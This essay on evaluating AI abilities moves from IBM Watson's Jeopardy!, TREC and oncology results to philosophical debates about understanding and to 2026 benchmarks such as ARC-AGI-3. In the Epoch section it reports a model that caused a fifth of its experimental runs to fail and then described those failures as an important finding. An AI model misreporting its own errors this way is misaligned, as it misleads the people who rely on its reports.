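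O'Leary also found that both chatbots sometimes gave a different and conflicting answer when given the same category and clue again. The result of a test that asks each clue once therefore depends partly on chance, even with the same set of clues, so a fair score has to average over several attempts. Repeating the clues could also give a rough estimate of confidence, because an answer given nine times in ten is probably safer to buzz on than one given four times in ten.

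## Check whether the ability carries over to other work

Watson's sparring record and its scores on old clues show how well it played the game IBM had tuned it for. An evaluator can test whether the ability carries over by running the system on a task nobody tuned it for and recording both its score and the work needed to raise that score. The amount of work matters because a skilled team with enough years can make a system good at most narrow tasks. If a few weeks of work are enough to reach a good score, most of the ability was already in the system.

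### IBM's test on plainer questions

IBM ran such a test with Carnegie Mellon University in mid-2008, using questions from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of US government competitions for search and question-answering systems. DeepQA got only about 35 percent of the TREC questions right, while at the time it got more than 50 percent of *Jeopardy!* clues right when it answered all of them. The TREC questions should have been easier, because they ask for facts without the puns and riddles of *Jeopardy!*.

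One reason is that DeepQA had learned from quiz clues how much weight to give each of its scorers. Ferrucci and colleagues note that some of those scorers matter more for TREC questions and others matter less.

To adapt the system, the team borrowed components from two older programs that had competed at TREC, IBM's PIQUANT and Carnegie Mellon's OpenEphyra. Some of these components worked out what type of answer a question called for, and others searched text for things of that type. The two programs classified answers differently, but DeepQA could use both sets of components without anyone reconciling the classifications. Finding and connecting the components took a few weeks. The team also retrained the ranking model on TREC questions to suit its weights to the new task.

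| Year | Accuracy on TREC before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 35% | over 60% |
| 2010 | 51% | 67% |

PIQUANT and OpenEphyra each scored below 50 percent on TREC questions, the task they were made for, and below 15 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues. The adapted DeepQA beat them on both tasks.

The scores before adaptation are the better evidence that the ability carried over. Between 2008 and 2010, the unadapted system gained about 16 points on TREC questions while the team was working mainly on *Jeopardy!*, so some of what the team built for the quiz evidently helped with questions from other sources.

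The scores after adaptation are harder to interpret. The few weeks of work don't include the time other engineers had already spent on the borrowed components, and the published totals don't separate the effect of those components from that of retraining. The second test also added a step that started from a model trained on *Jeopardy!* clues. TREC was similar to *Jeopardy!*, too, since both tasks ask for a single fact that somebody has probably written down. Ferrucci and colleagues acknowledge that this was just one adaptation experiment.

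### From quiz clues to patients

Medicine was a much bigger step. Big Think's *Dr. Watson, I Presume?* reported that IBM and Nuance, a maker of voice-recognition software, announced plans to use Watson in health care before the televised contest was over. Watson would take in huge quantities of medical text and help doctors diagnose conditions or plan treatment, perhaps in reply to spoken questions. The article warned that this could be far harder than winning a game show. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that week that IBM was also talking to an electronics retailer about a version that would advise shoppers.

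A year later, an IBM medical scientist listed the quiz system's limits in the slides *Clinical Decision Support* (Kohn, 2012). The system worked only in English, served one questioner at a time and used a fixed library. It also needed past questions and answers to train on. *Jeopardy!* had supplied plenty, since every old clue came with a response that the show had ruled correct.

Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, describe a small equivalent in medicine, with 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition held by the American College of Physicians. One asks for the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis (the APC gene). Much as for TREC, IBM would load textbooks, clinical guidelines and research articles, then retrain the weights on sample questions. A question like this is a *Jeopardy!* clue with harder vocabulary, so answering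 it correctly would have shown little about whether Watson could help treat patients.

Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, explain the difference with a case. A 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes has progressive kidney failure. Her haemoglobin is 9 grams per decilitre, and her red blood cells look normal under the microscope. What is the problem? Probably no single document contains the answer, but several facts lead to it:

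- Low haemoglobin indicates anaemia, and with normal red cells it is the type called normocytic.
- The kidneys produce erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red cells, so a patient with kidney failure may lack it.
- A lack of erythropoietin causes normocytic anaemia, so this is the likely diagnosis.

Watson would have treated the whole story as one question. The IBM team therefore built WatsonPaths, a new system that picked out the findings, asked Watson smaller factual questions, linked the answers in a graph and calculated which conclusion had the most support. On multiple-choice questions from medical test preparation, it did significantly better than Watson alone.

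This is the clearest sign of a limit in the technology itself, rather than in how IBM sold it. Watson's ability to answer factual questions carried over and was useful, but IBM had to add most of the reasoning that connected the facts. Even the first step, extracting findings from patient descriptions, was difficult. The program that did this had a precision of 71 percent and missed about a third of the findings it should have extracted, even though the descriptions came from exam questions, which are usually tidier than hospital records.

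### How Watson for Oncology learned

IBM's best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, sorted treatments for each cancer patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, and CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, describes their early work on lung cancer. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) reports that the training took more than four years.

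According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, the cancer-care product could process doctors' notes, studies and guidelines, but its recommendations were based entirely on its training, not on its own conclusions about those documents. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* describes the work as slow, with much handcrafting, because the team had to test each version with new questions.

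Much of this was a data problem. Cancer treatment has no equivalent of the Jeopardy! host to rule on each answer, and good doctors sometimes disagree, so the hospital's own judgments had to serve as the correct answers. The product could therefore hardly be better than the hospital's doctors, and it might pick up their local habits. Judged by the work needed, Watson's ability carried over much less well here than to TREC, because it took years of training instead of a few weeks.

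### What the hospital studies measured

Hospitals in Asia tested the product by comparing its advice with their own. For example, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, looked back at 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer at a Korean hospital and compared the software's recommendations with those of the hospital's team of specialists.

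Zhou and colleagues combined nine such studies of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. In the eight studies that allow the calculation, 81.5 percent of 1,807 patients received a treatment the software rated "recommended" or "for consideration". If only "recommended" counts as agreement, the figure falls to 52.7 percent of all 2,463 patients. In the seven studies with a full breakdown, the doctors chose a treatment the software advised against for about 10 percent of patients and one it did not cover for another 6 percent.

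The table uses the more generous definition of agreement. Stage IV is cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body.

| Cancer | Patients | Agreement, stages I–III | Agreement, stage IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 91% | 82% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91% | 75% |
| Lung | 374 | 63% | 91% |
| Gastric | 107 | 69% | 42% |

A single average can hide even larger differences. The review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* includes a breast cancer study by Liu and colleagues in which the software and the doctors agreed on 99.6 percent of hormone treatments after surgery, but on only 7 percent in advanced disease. In a Chinese study of chemotherapy by Pan and colleagues, overall agreement was 69 percent, but the software rated the doctors' choice "recommended" for only 25 percent of patients.

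Another test suggests that some of the disagreement came from the software. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts gave 223 opinions on 88 cases without seeing the software's advice. They chose a treatment the software rated "recommended" 78.5 percent of the time and one it rated "not recommended" 12.1 percent of the time. Seven cases accounted for 59 percent of the "not recommended" choices, and at least two experts disagreed with the software on each of them. If these conflicts had come only from individual taste, they would probably have been spread across more cases. The expert who had once worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose a "recommended" treatment 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. That gap fits the idea that the software had learned that hospital's habits, but it could also be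 chance.

These percentages measure how often the software and the doctors agreed, so they are not success rates like Watson's precision on clues. The software and the doctors can agree on a poor treatment or disagree when both choices are reasonable. Seven of the nine studies that Zhou and colleagues combined did not blind anyone or did not say how they had done it. Zhou and colleagues think this did not affect the results, but doctors who know the software's advice may move towards it. Better evidence would come from randomly assigning patients to doctors with or without the software and comparing the patients' outcomes.

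Scientific American found that IBM had strongly promoted Watson for cancer care without publishing any scientific papers on how it affected doctors and patients. That was a marketing failure whether or not the product worked. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean cancer specialist who had used Watson, was more patient, saying it was at the "toddler stage".

### The MD Anderson project

In October 2013, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced a separate tool, the Oncology Expert Advisor. It was meant to analyse the records of lung cancer and leukaemia patients so doctors could give advice and match patients with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016, by which time it had paid outside firms more than $62.1 million, not counting its own staff time.

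*MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the project's focus changed several times and that pilot tests at other hospitals never took place. *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (The Cancer Letter, 2017) reports that University of Texas auditors found MD Anderson had skirted the university's purchasing rules.

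The audit is strong evidence that the project was poorly managed but almost no evidence about the software, so it can't support the common claim that the project proves Watson failed at medicine. According to the audit, its results are not an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities. IBM called the project a success and said that MD Anderson could probably have put the tool to use. IBM also said that the tool's recommendations agreed with experts 90 percent of the time. Like the hospital studies, that figure measures agreement rather than benefit to patients, and without the pilots nobody could check how the tool worked elsewhere.

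### One name for different systems

The Watson that played Jeopardy! in 2011 searched a library of text and returned one answer with a probability. Watson for Oncology ranked treatments according to what doctors at one hospital had taught it, and the MD Anderson tool was a separate project. IBM sold both cancer tools under the Watson name, which encouraged buyers to expect the ability they had seen on television. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the cancer tools' problems as proof that the quiz machine could not answer questions.

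In 2022 IBM sold its health business, Watson Health, to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. IBM received about $1 billion for a division that had cost it about $4 billion. The loss shows how badly IBM misjudged what it could sell, but not how much of the trouble came from the software.

### High scores and ordinary work in 2026

The same question applies to current AI models, which score far higher on tests than Watson could have. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested leading models on its employees' work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch sets for its staff, so a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

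*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 percent in October. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

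The parallel with Watson is only partial, because nobody had to build a new system around these models or train them for four years before they could attempt the work. A person still has to spend time checking and fixing the results. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the response length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined jobs such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

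## Compare what the game demands with the range of human reasoning

Epoch's employees plan experiments, draw charts and explain their findings. A *Jeopardy!* player does none of this, and IBM built Watson to do only what a player does. An evaluator should therefore list what a player must do to answer a clue and compare it with the reasoning people do outside the game before treating the match as evidence about reasoning in general.

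### What a clue requires

Almost every clue requires recall, but the wording often hides what the player has to recall. Ferrucci and colleagues cite a clue from the category "Lincoln Blogs" in which the writer complains that Secretary Chase has submitted something for the third time and says he is accepting it. The answer is Chase's resignation. A player has to see that Abraham Lincoln is the imaginary blogger and know what a cabinet secretary might submit more than once. Single words can also be ambiguous. Jennings wrote in Slate that Watson was very good at working out whether "Blondie" meant the cookie, the comic strip or the band.

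Players also have to know when they are unsure, because a wrong response costs money. Many written exams do not test this, since a blank and a wrong answer both score zero.

| Ability | Did the 2011 match test it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Yes | Nearly every clue needs it |
| Understanding indirect wording | Yes | "Lincoln Blogs" |
| Combining two facts | Sometimes | Some clues contain a smaller question |
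| Wordplay | Yes, mostly in familiar forms | "Rhyme Time" comes back year after year |
| Knowing when one is unsure | Yes | Wrong responses lose money |
| Recognizing pictures and sounds | No | The match left out audiovisual clues |
| Learning a new rule on the spot | Hardly | The match left out special-instruction clues |
| Planning | Only for bets and squares | A separate program did this without using the clue's words |
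| Conversation | No | One response normally ends the exchange |
| Everyday physical and causal reasoning | Rarely | Somebody has usually written the answer down |
| Explaining an answer | No | A correct name earns full value whatever the reason for it |

The text-only restriction accounts for only two of the gaps, one for pictures and sounds and one for new rules. Every episode, including those Jennings won, leaves the other abilities largely untested. We still take a quiz champion to be generally intelligent, because a person who can see the joke in "Lincoln Blogs" can almost certainly also discuss it, explain it and find the way home. Engineers can build one of these abilities without the others, so the same score is much weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine.

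Jeopardy! awards the same money whether a contestant reasons out an answer or remembers it. The $1,000 clue about the gymnast George Eyser is an example. *Watson's Mistakes* (2015), a blog post on three of the machine's errors, points out that Jennings needed common sense to guess that Eyser had only one hand, since a gymnast on the parallel bars normally uses all his limbs. With more time, he might have used good physical reasoning to conclude that an artificial hand in 1904 would have been too crude for the bars, while a wooden leg would have mattered less. A contestant who had read about Eyser would not have needed any of this reasoning to earn the $1,000.

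### How much inference two linked facts take

The clue about the northernmost country without diplomatic relations with the United States is one of the harder kinds in IBM's paper, because the answer to one question becomes part of the next. A player who works it out properly does the following:

1. Find the countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States at the time, which were Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.
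2. Put them into the rest of the clue, which now asks which of the four is farthest north.
3. Recall roughly where each one lies. Cuba is at about 22 degrees north, Bhutan at 27, Iran at 32 and North Korea at 40.
4. Pick the largest number.

Answering this takes one list, four locations and three comparisons of latitude. It requires real inference, because the answer need not appear in any document that mentions both diplomacy and latitude, but a schoolchild with an atlas could do it.

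A player could also skip most of the steps. News stories about countries without American embassies often mention North Korea, and its name contains the word "north", so a program that only matched words might choose it without comparing any locations. The correct answer wouldn't reveal whether the program had compared them, but changing the clue could. If the clue asked for the country farthest south, the answer would be Cuba, and a program that relied on the matching word would probably get it wrong.

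Other clues give two descriptions of the same thing. One, in the category "'Rap' Sheet", asks for an archaic term for a mischievous child that can also mean a rogue. The answer is "rapscallion". Ferrucci and colleagues would not expect one sentence in Watson's library to contain both descriptions, so the software could answer each part separately and look for an answer common to both. This takes even less inference, because neither part depends on the other and the category title supplies the first three letters.

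### Whether Watson understood the clues

In the weeks after the broadcast, several writers argued about whether Watson had understood anything. Their arguments are easier to judge if we separate those that depend on Watson's inability to see and hear, those that depend on IBM's method, and those that would apply to any computer.

**Searle.** The philosopher John Searle had set out his best-known argument three decades earlier, in *Minds Brains Programs*. He imagines himself with batches of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and instructions in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people who supply the symbols call one batch a story and another batch questions about it, and they call the symbols he gives back answers. His imaginary program was a question-answering system, so Watson was an obvious case for him. In a Wall Street Journal essay, which the blog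 post *Just FYI* quotes at length, he applied the argument to Watson. It has three steps:

1. The man in the room gives perfect answers by following the program, and he understands no Chinese.
2. A digital computer running the program has nothing that the man lacks.
3. So the computer does not understand Chinese either.

"Symbols are not meanings," he wrote. In his view, Watson did not understand the questions or its own answers, and did not know it had won.

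Giving Watson a camera and a microphone would not have changed Searle's mind. He had already considered a robot with a television camera and replied that its signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. A better program would not have helped either, since the man could follow any program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the target is functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles. The argument would apply equally to a Watson that lost every game and to one that could chat with the host, so an evaluator cannot use it to measure anything.

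The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Searle's Chinese Room argument in his book *How to Create a Mind*. According to *Kurt Kurzweil's Systemhood Argument vs. Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (2015), a critical blog post, Kurzweil argues that the man corresponds only to a computer's central processor. He argues that the man and his rulebook together do understand Chinese, because otherwise they could not answer questions convincingly. The philosopher Ned Block makes a related point, that if Bill does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that a system containing Bill doesn't.

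Block is right that the weak step in Searle's argument is the move from the man to the whole system. As Kurzweil wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." But rejecting that step doesn't show that the system understands. For that, Kurzweil relies on behaviour, and the blog's author objects that a thermometer would then understand heat, because it always responds to it correctly. This objection is too quick, because a thermometer responds to one quantity in one way, while the room has to cope with any question a Chinese speaker thinks of. Kurzweil had made a similar point in an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, arguing that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't really understand the language.

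Even if we accept Kurzweil's standard, Watson had not yet met it. It gave one short response to each clue, and no rival or host could ask what it meant by "What is a leg?" Its answers about milk and the grasshopper's diet suggest that a few follow-up questions would have shown that it fell short. Kurzweil's reply is a good defence of a machine that can hold a conversation, but the match didn't test whether Watson could.

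Current language models can hold a conversation, and Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that they have fatally undermined the Chinese room argument. Bishop, Nasuto and Coecke defend Searle with Watson in mind. They review two experiments, one in quantum physics and one in a game with a pictographic language, in which mechanically following simple rules produced behaviour that looked like understanding. These examples show that behaviour in a narrow field can mislead, which is a good reason to test a machine more widely. They don't show that no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding.

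Stanley Fish, a law professor, criticized Watson in a New York Times column two days before Searle's essay. The Scientist's *Speaking of Science* quotes him as calling the win "a wholly formal achievement that involves no knowledge". The blog post *What Computers Can't Do* (2011) reproduces more of his reasoning, which he took largely from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Fish argues that people are always in a situation, with purposes and expectations already in place, while a computer begins with separate pieces of data and can never combine enough of them to make a situation. He says its programmers have to amend the rules when something unexpected happens, and eventually every new case requires another amendment.

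Much of this argument is about one way of programming computers, although Fish presents it as a limit on all of them. Early AI typically used rules that programmers wrote and amended. Watson learned its weights from old clues, and no programmer wrote a rule for how much a category title should count.

In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) concede that the old arguments against rule-based programs don't apply to Watson, and offer a better one based on the Toronto error. A clue under "U.S. Cities" might state that Rochester, New York, grew because of its location on "this", and the answer would be the Erie Canal, which is not a city. Watson learned from such clues to treat a mismatch between category and answer as only mild evidence against the answer. People see at once that the mismatch is irrelevant for the canal but rules out Toronto. Kelly and Dreyfus argue that Watson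 only measured past frequencies, which are no guide to relevance, while people can tell what is relevant because things matter to them.

Kelly and Dreyfus's diagnosis of Watson is convincing, but their conclusion is not. In one clue, a city can be located on "this", so "this" is probably a river or a canal. In the airport clue, "its" refers to something with at least two airports, probably a city, so the category should count heavily. A program could learn from such wording how much weight to give the category, without caring who wins. The error therefore shows a fault in Watson's method. Kelly and Dreyfus don't treat it as a limit on every machine either, since they regard robots that act in the physical world as a possible step in the right direction. They consider this research irrelevant to Watson, which has no useful bodily interaction with the world. Of all these arguments, theirs and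 Fish's come closest to being about the text-only input, but a camera would not have satisfied them, because they want a machine that lives among things and has something at stake.

IBM's team may have disagreed with the critics less than the headlines suggested. Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool* notes that Watson's builders were careful in interviews not to claim that it simulated human thought.

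In Slate, Jennings described how Watson picks out key words, looks for associations with them, checks the best ones against the context and buzzes when its confidence is high enough. He was convinced that his own brain was doing "more or less the same thing". But Kelly and Dreyfus quote him as also saying that the resemblance was an illusion and that "every so often you see the cracks". Years later he told Gary Marcus, in Aventine's podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!*, that an AI doesn't make mistakes the way a weak human player does and can go badly wrong.

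Jennings's remarks are about method, so unlike Searle's argument, they could be true or false of Watson in particular. Errors are better evidence here than introspection, because people have little access to how a name comes to mind. If Watson had worked as Jennings does, its wrong answers should have resembled his. *Watson's Mistakes* reports that on the art period clue, Jennings guessed cubism and Rutter impressionism, while Watson named Picasso. Such errors show that Watson checked its answers differently from people, but it may still have recalled names by association much as Jennings described. Boris Katz, an MIT researcher on question answering, therefore goes too far when he concludes in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) that these errors show Watson was incapable of anything like human cognition.

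| Position | Does it depend on text-only input? | Does it depend on Watson's method? | Does it apply to any computer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle: Watson did not understand | No | No | Yes |
| Kurzweil: a system that answers convincingly understands | No | No, only on how good the answers are | Yes |
| Fish: Watson had no situation to think in | Partly, but a camera would not be enough | Partly | He thought so |
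| Kelly and Dreyfus: Watson had no sense of relevance | Partly, for the same reason | Yes | Perhaps not to robots |
| Jennings: Watson worked much as he did | No | Yes | No |

### Sentences whose answer nobody has written down

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a test that avoids the dispute over understanding and is also hard to pass by searching text. In 2011 he proposed what he called Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar sentence in the 1970s. This is one of Levesque's examples:

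*The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too big. What was too big?*

The answer is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", the answer becomes the suitcase. Grammar does not help, because "it" could refer to either object. Searching is unlikely to help either, because there are no articles about this trophy and this suitcase. The reader has to know that a thing fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container.

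Watson's word-count and phrase-alignment scorers would have rated the trophy and the suitcase almost equally, as they did Ford and Nixon. Comparing grammar separated Ford from Nixon, but it would have failed here because both readings are grammatical.

Changing one word also makes the score easy to interpret. A program that ignores the difference between "big" and "small" gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and scores 50 percent. Levesque ruled out sentences that give the answer away, such as one in which women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant. Pills can't be pregnant, so a program could find the answer by association without understanding the sentence.

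Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a “fraud”* (2019) uses a similar schema, about an axe and a tree, to criticize Watson. The comparison is fair. Winograd schemas consist entirely of text, so Watson could have taken the test under the same text-only restriction. The match didn't test everyday physical reasoning because quiz clues rarely require it, and adding picture clues would not have changed that.

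The schemas worked as a test of machines for less than ten years. The best program in the first formal contest, in 2016, got 58 percent, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models were reaching about 90 percent, close to human scores, and in 2022 a group that included two of Levesque's collaborators published a review called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. As of 2026, the original schemas no longer distinguish strong programs from people. The high scores are hard to interpret, though, because the schemas had been on the web for years and a model may have been trained on them or on similar sentences.

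### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, a software engineer, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a fixed task is, alone, weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or practice data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for, taking account of what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

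By this standard, Watson's preparation matters as much as its score. Ferrucci and colleagues report more than 5,500 experiments in three years, each using about 2,000 hours of processor time. That comes to about 11 million hours, or 1,250 years on a single processor. Watson's skill also depended on the clues staying much the same. Ferrucci told Aventine that a colleague realized the team had never looked at its results in chronological order. When they did, they saw that performance fell by 10 percent at about the mid-1980s, because the show's writing had changed. Watson would have been a match for champions on the older clues but only a decent player on the newer ones, and the team had to do a lot more work to recover. Adapting Watson to TREC took only a few weeks, though, so its efficiency was not always poor.

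Chollet built a test, ARC, on this idea. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), instead uses small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. This is a harder version of "Decode the Postal Codes" because no host explains the task. The scoring compares the number of actions a program uses with the number people needed. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn.

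People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize that September, reports that the model scored up to 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent in a year.

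These results count against the general form of Fish's argument. He thought computers could not adjust to the unfamiliar because rules can never cover everything unexpected, but these programs discover rules that no programmer gave them. The games are still small and closed, with a goal that the program has to find, so they are far from the everyday situations Fish had in mind.

An ARC score is limited partly because the test counts actions inside the game and leaves out most other resources used. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) estimates that leading models used 20 to 40 times as much effort as humans to approach human scores on the first version. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the games cost about $19,000, and nobody counts its training.

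Doing well on a benchmark can also become a skill of its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence, though it credits the test with exposing failures that high scores on familiar tasks can hide. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the grid puzzles and 75.56 percent on the games, on the public leaderboards, with an open model and modest hardware. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules and record which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices rather than any single component. IBM's team explained Watson in almost the same way, but the important difference is that Frieder did not train the model on the test games. According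 to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas.

### Whether both sides face the same limits

In a 2020 paper on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone raised another problem, that a system's performance on a given occasion may not reflect its competence, meaning what it knows or can do. He borrowed this distinction from linguistics. A tired person who misreads a word still knows how to read. A comparison meant to reveal competence should therefore put both sides under matched constraints, either by limiting the machine in the ways people are limited or by limiting people in the ways the machine is.

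One of Firestone's own experiments, with Zhenglong Zhou, shows why this matters. Image-recognition programs sometimes give absurd labels to patterns that look meaningless to people. The programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say "that's just a pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the machine's labels, they tended to pick the same ones as the machine, so the absurd labels don't prove that the programs see nothing as we do.

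The ARC games are a current example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly partly because of the software that connected it to the games. OpenAI turned on two settings, one that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories so that it could continue. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize now tests both with its standard software, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves.

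| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score, standard software | ARC-AGI-3 score, with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard software with 81.2 percent, according to Faisal. Gemini gains 48 points from the adapter, more than the 31 points separating it from Claude on the standard software. The standard software is better for ranking companies' models, since it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers did not lose their train of thought between moves.

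Firestone's distinction can become an excuse if people blame every failure on the test conditions. OpenAI's experiment shows how to avoid this by changing a condition and checking the score. If the score rises, the original condition was hiding an ability, and if it stays the same, the ability is probably missing.

In the 2011 match, the phrase "could not see or hear" covers two different limits. Watson repeated "the 1920s" because nobody sent it Jennings's response, so that error is weak evidence of how well it could answer questions. A camera would have given Watson a picture of the B-52, but IBM had built nothing that could recognize the plane, so leaving out the audiovisual clues hid the fact that Watson lacked this ability.

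## Design a comparison that needs no text-only restriction

IBM excluded pictures and sound from the 2011 match because Watson could not process them. Current AI models accept images and recorded speech as well as text, so an organizer can include every kind of *Jeopardy!* clue and test machines on each. It is harder to choose rules that make human and machine scores comparable.

### Give both sides the same channels

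Firestone's argument for matched constraints implies that the machine should receive the same input as the human players, at the same moment and in the same form. For a quiz, that means a video feed of the board and the sound of the host's voice, without a typed copy of the clue.

The closest existing contest, QANTA, removes only part of the text-only restriction. This quiz competition for people and AI systems added photographs, artworks, maps and diagrams to its questions in 2026, so the machines have to interpret images. They still don't have to understand speech. According to QANTA's *Computer Teams*, a moderator reads the words aloud to the human players, but the machines get them as text, one word at a time.

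The timing is also uneven. Under QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see a picture while the moderator reads the accompanying words, but a computer gets it only after the moderator has finished them. The organizers want to allow for human reaction time, but the delay seems too long for that. If the passage has 15 words and the moderator reads 2.5 words a second, people see the picture six seconds before the computer gets it, while a reaction takes about a quarter of a second. People also need some time to take the picture in, but a fixed delay of a second or so would be easier to defend.

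Under QANTA's *Human Rules*, human players hear a rival's wrong answer, but a computer is told only that somebody has answered wrongly. A machine could therefore repeat an opponent's wrong answer immediately, as Watson did with "the 1920s" in 2011. Giving the computer a microphone feed would prevent this.

Machines have also competed in speech, though not in ways that measure accuracy. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued about pre-school subsidies with Harish Natarajan for 25 minutes, and the audience voted Natarajan the winner, according to Fortune (2019). An audience vote depends on delivery as much as on facts. In March 2026, VentureBeat described Voice Showdown, a ranking of 11 AI models by the company Scale AI. In the part with spoken prompts and written replies, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 1,073 points, five more than Gemini 3 Flash. But the ranking is based on which reply users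 prefer, and people often don't know the answer to what they ask, so a fluent wrong reply can win.

### Put the excluded clues back

The best-documented result on questions with pictures is in Das and Provath (2026), *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*. They entered QANTA 2026 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was old by then. It attempted 94.2 percent of the questions that players may interrupt and got 72.5 percent of its attempts right, or about 68 percent of all such questions. They had set it to answer only when it rated its confidence at 90 percent or more, so it was badly overconfident.

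This is weak evidence of how well the model could see. Only some of the questions had pictures, and the published score combines them with the rest. The system drew its candidate answers from the words and used the picture mainly to check those answers, so the words alone may have been enough for many questions. It also didn't play against people live, because QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* simulates competition from records of when people buzzed.

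An organizer can deal with the first problem by trying each picture question on a few test players without the picture. The B-52 clue would pass this check. If most test players can answer a question without its picture, the organizer should count it as a text question.

Sound needs its own group of questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players chose AI teammates from 16 systems and could mute them. Teams muted their AI teammates up to 30 percent more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, where the systems made more mistakes. Those systems worked only with text, so they had trouble even with written questions about music.

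No published contest between people and machines seems to have a host explain a new rule that players must apply at once, as special-instruction clues do. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest, but its players have to discover the rules themselves. Following a rule just explained is probably easier, but a clue like "Vain" also requires the player to take a word apart letter by letter.

Question writers should not target either side's weaknesses. In *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), expert writers saw GPT-3.5's guess after every sentence they wrote, and revised the question until the model was wrong on all but the last sentence or two. This method is good for finding a model's weaknesses but poor for comparing it with people, because it selects questions that a machine gets wrong. IBM had feared that the show's writers would also target its machine's weaknesses. Even so, QANTA's *2024 Human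 vs. Computer Competition* shows that GPT-4o, a newer model, won 14 of its 18 games against human teams in that year's contest, which used the GRACE questions.

### Keep speed apart from knowledge

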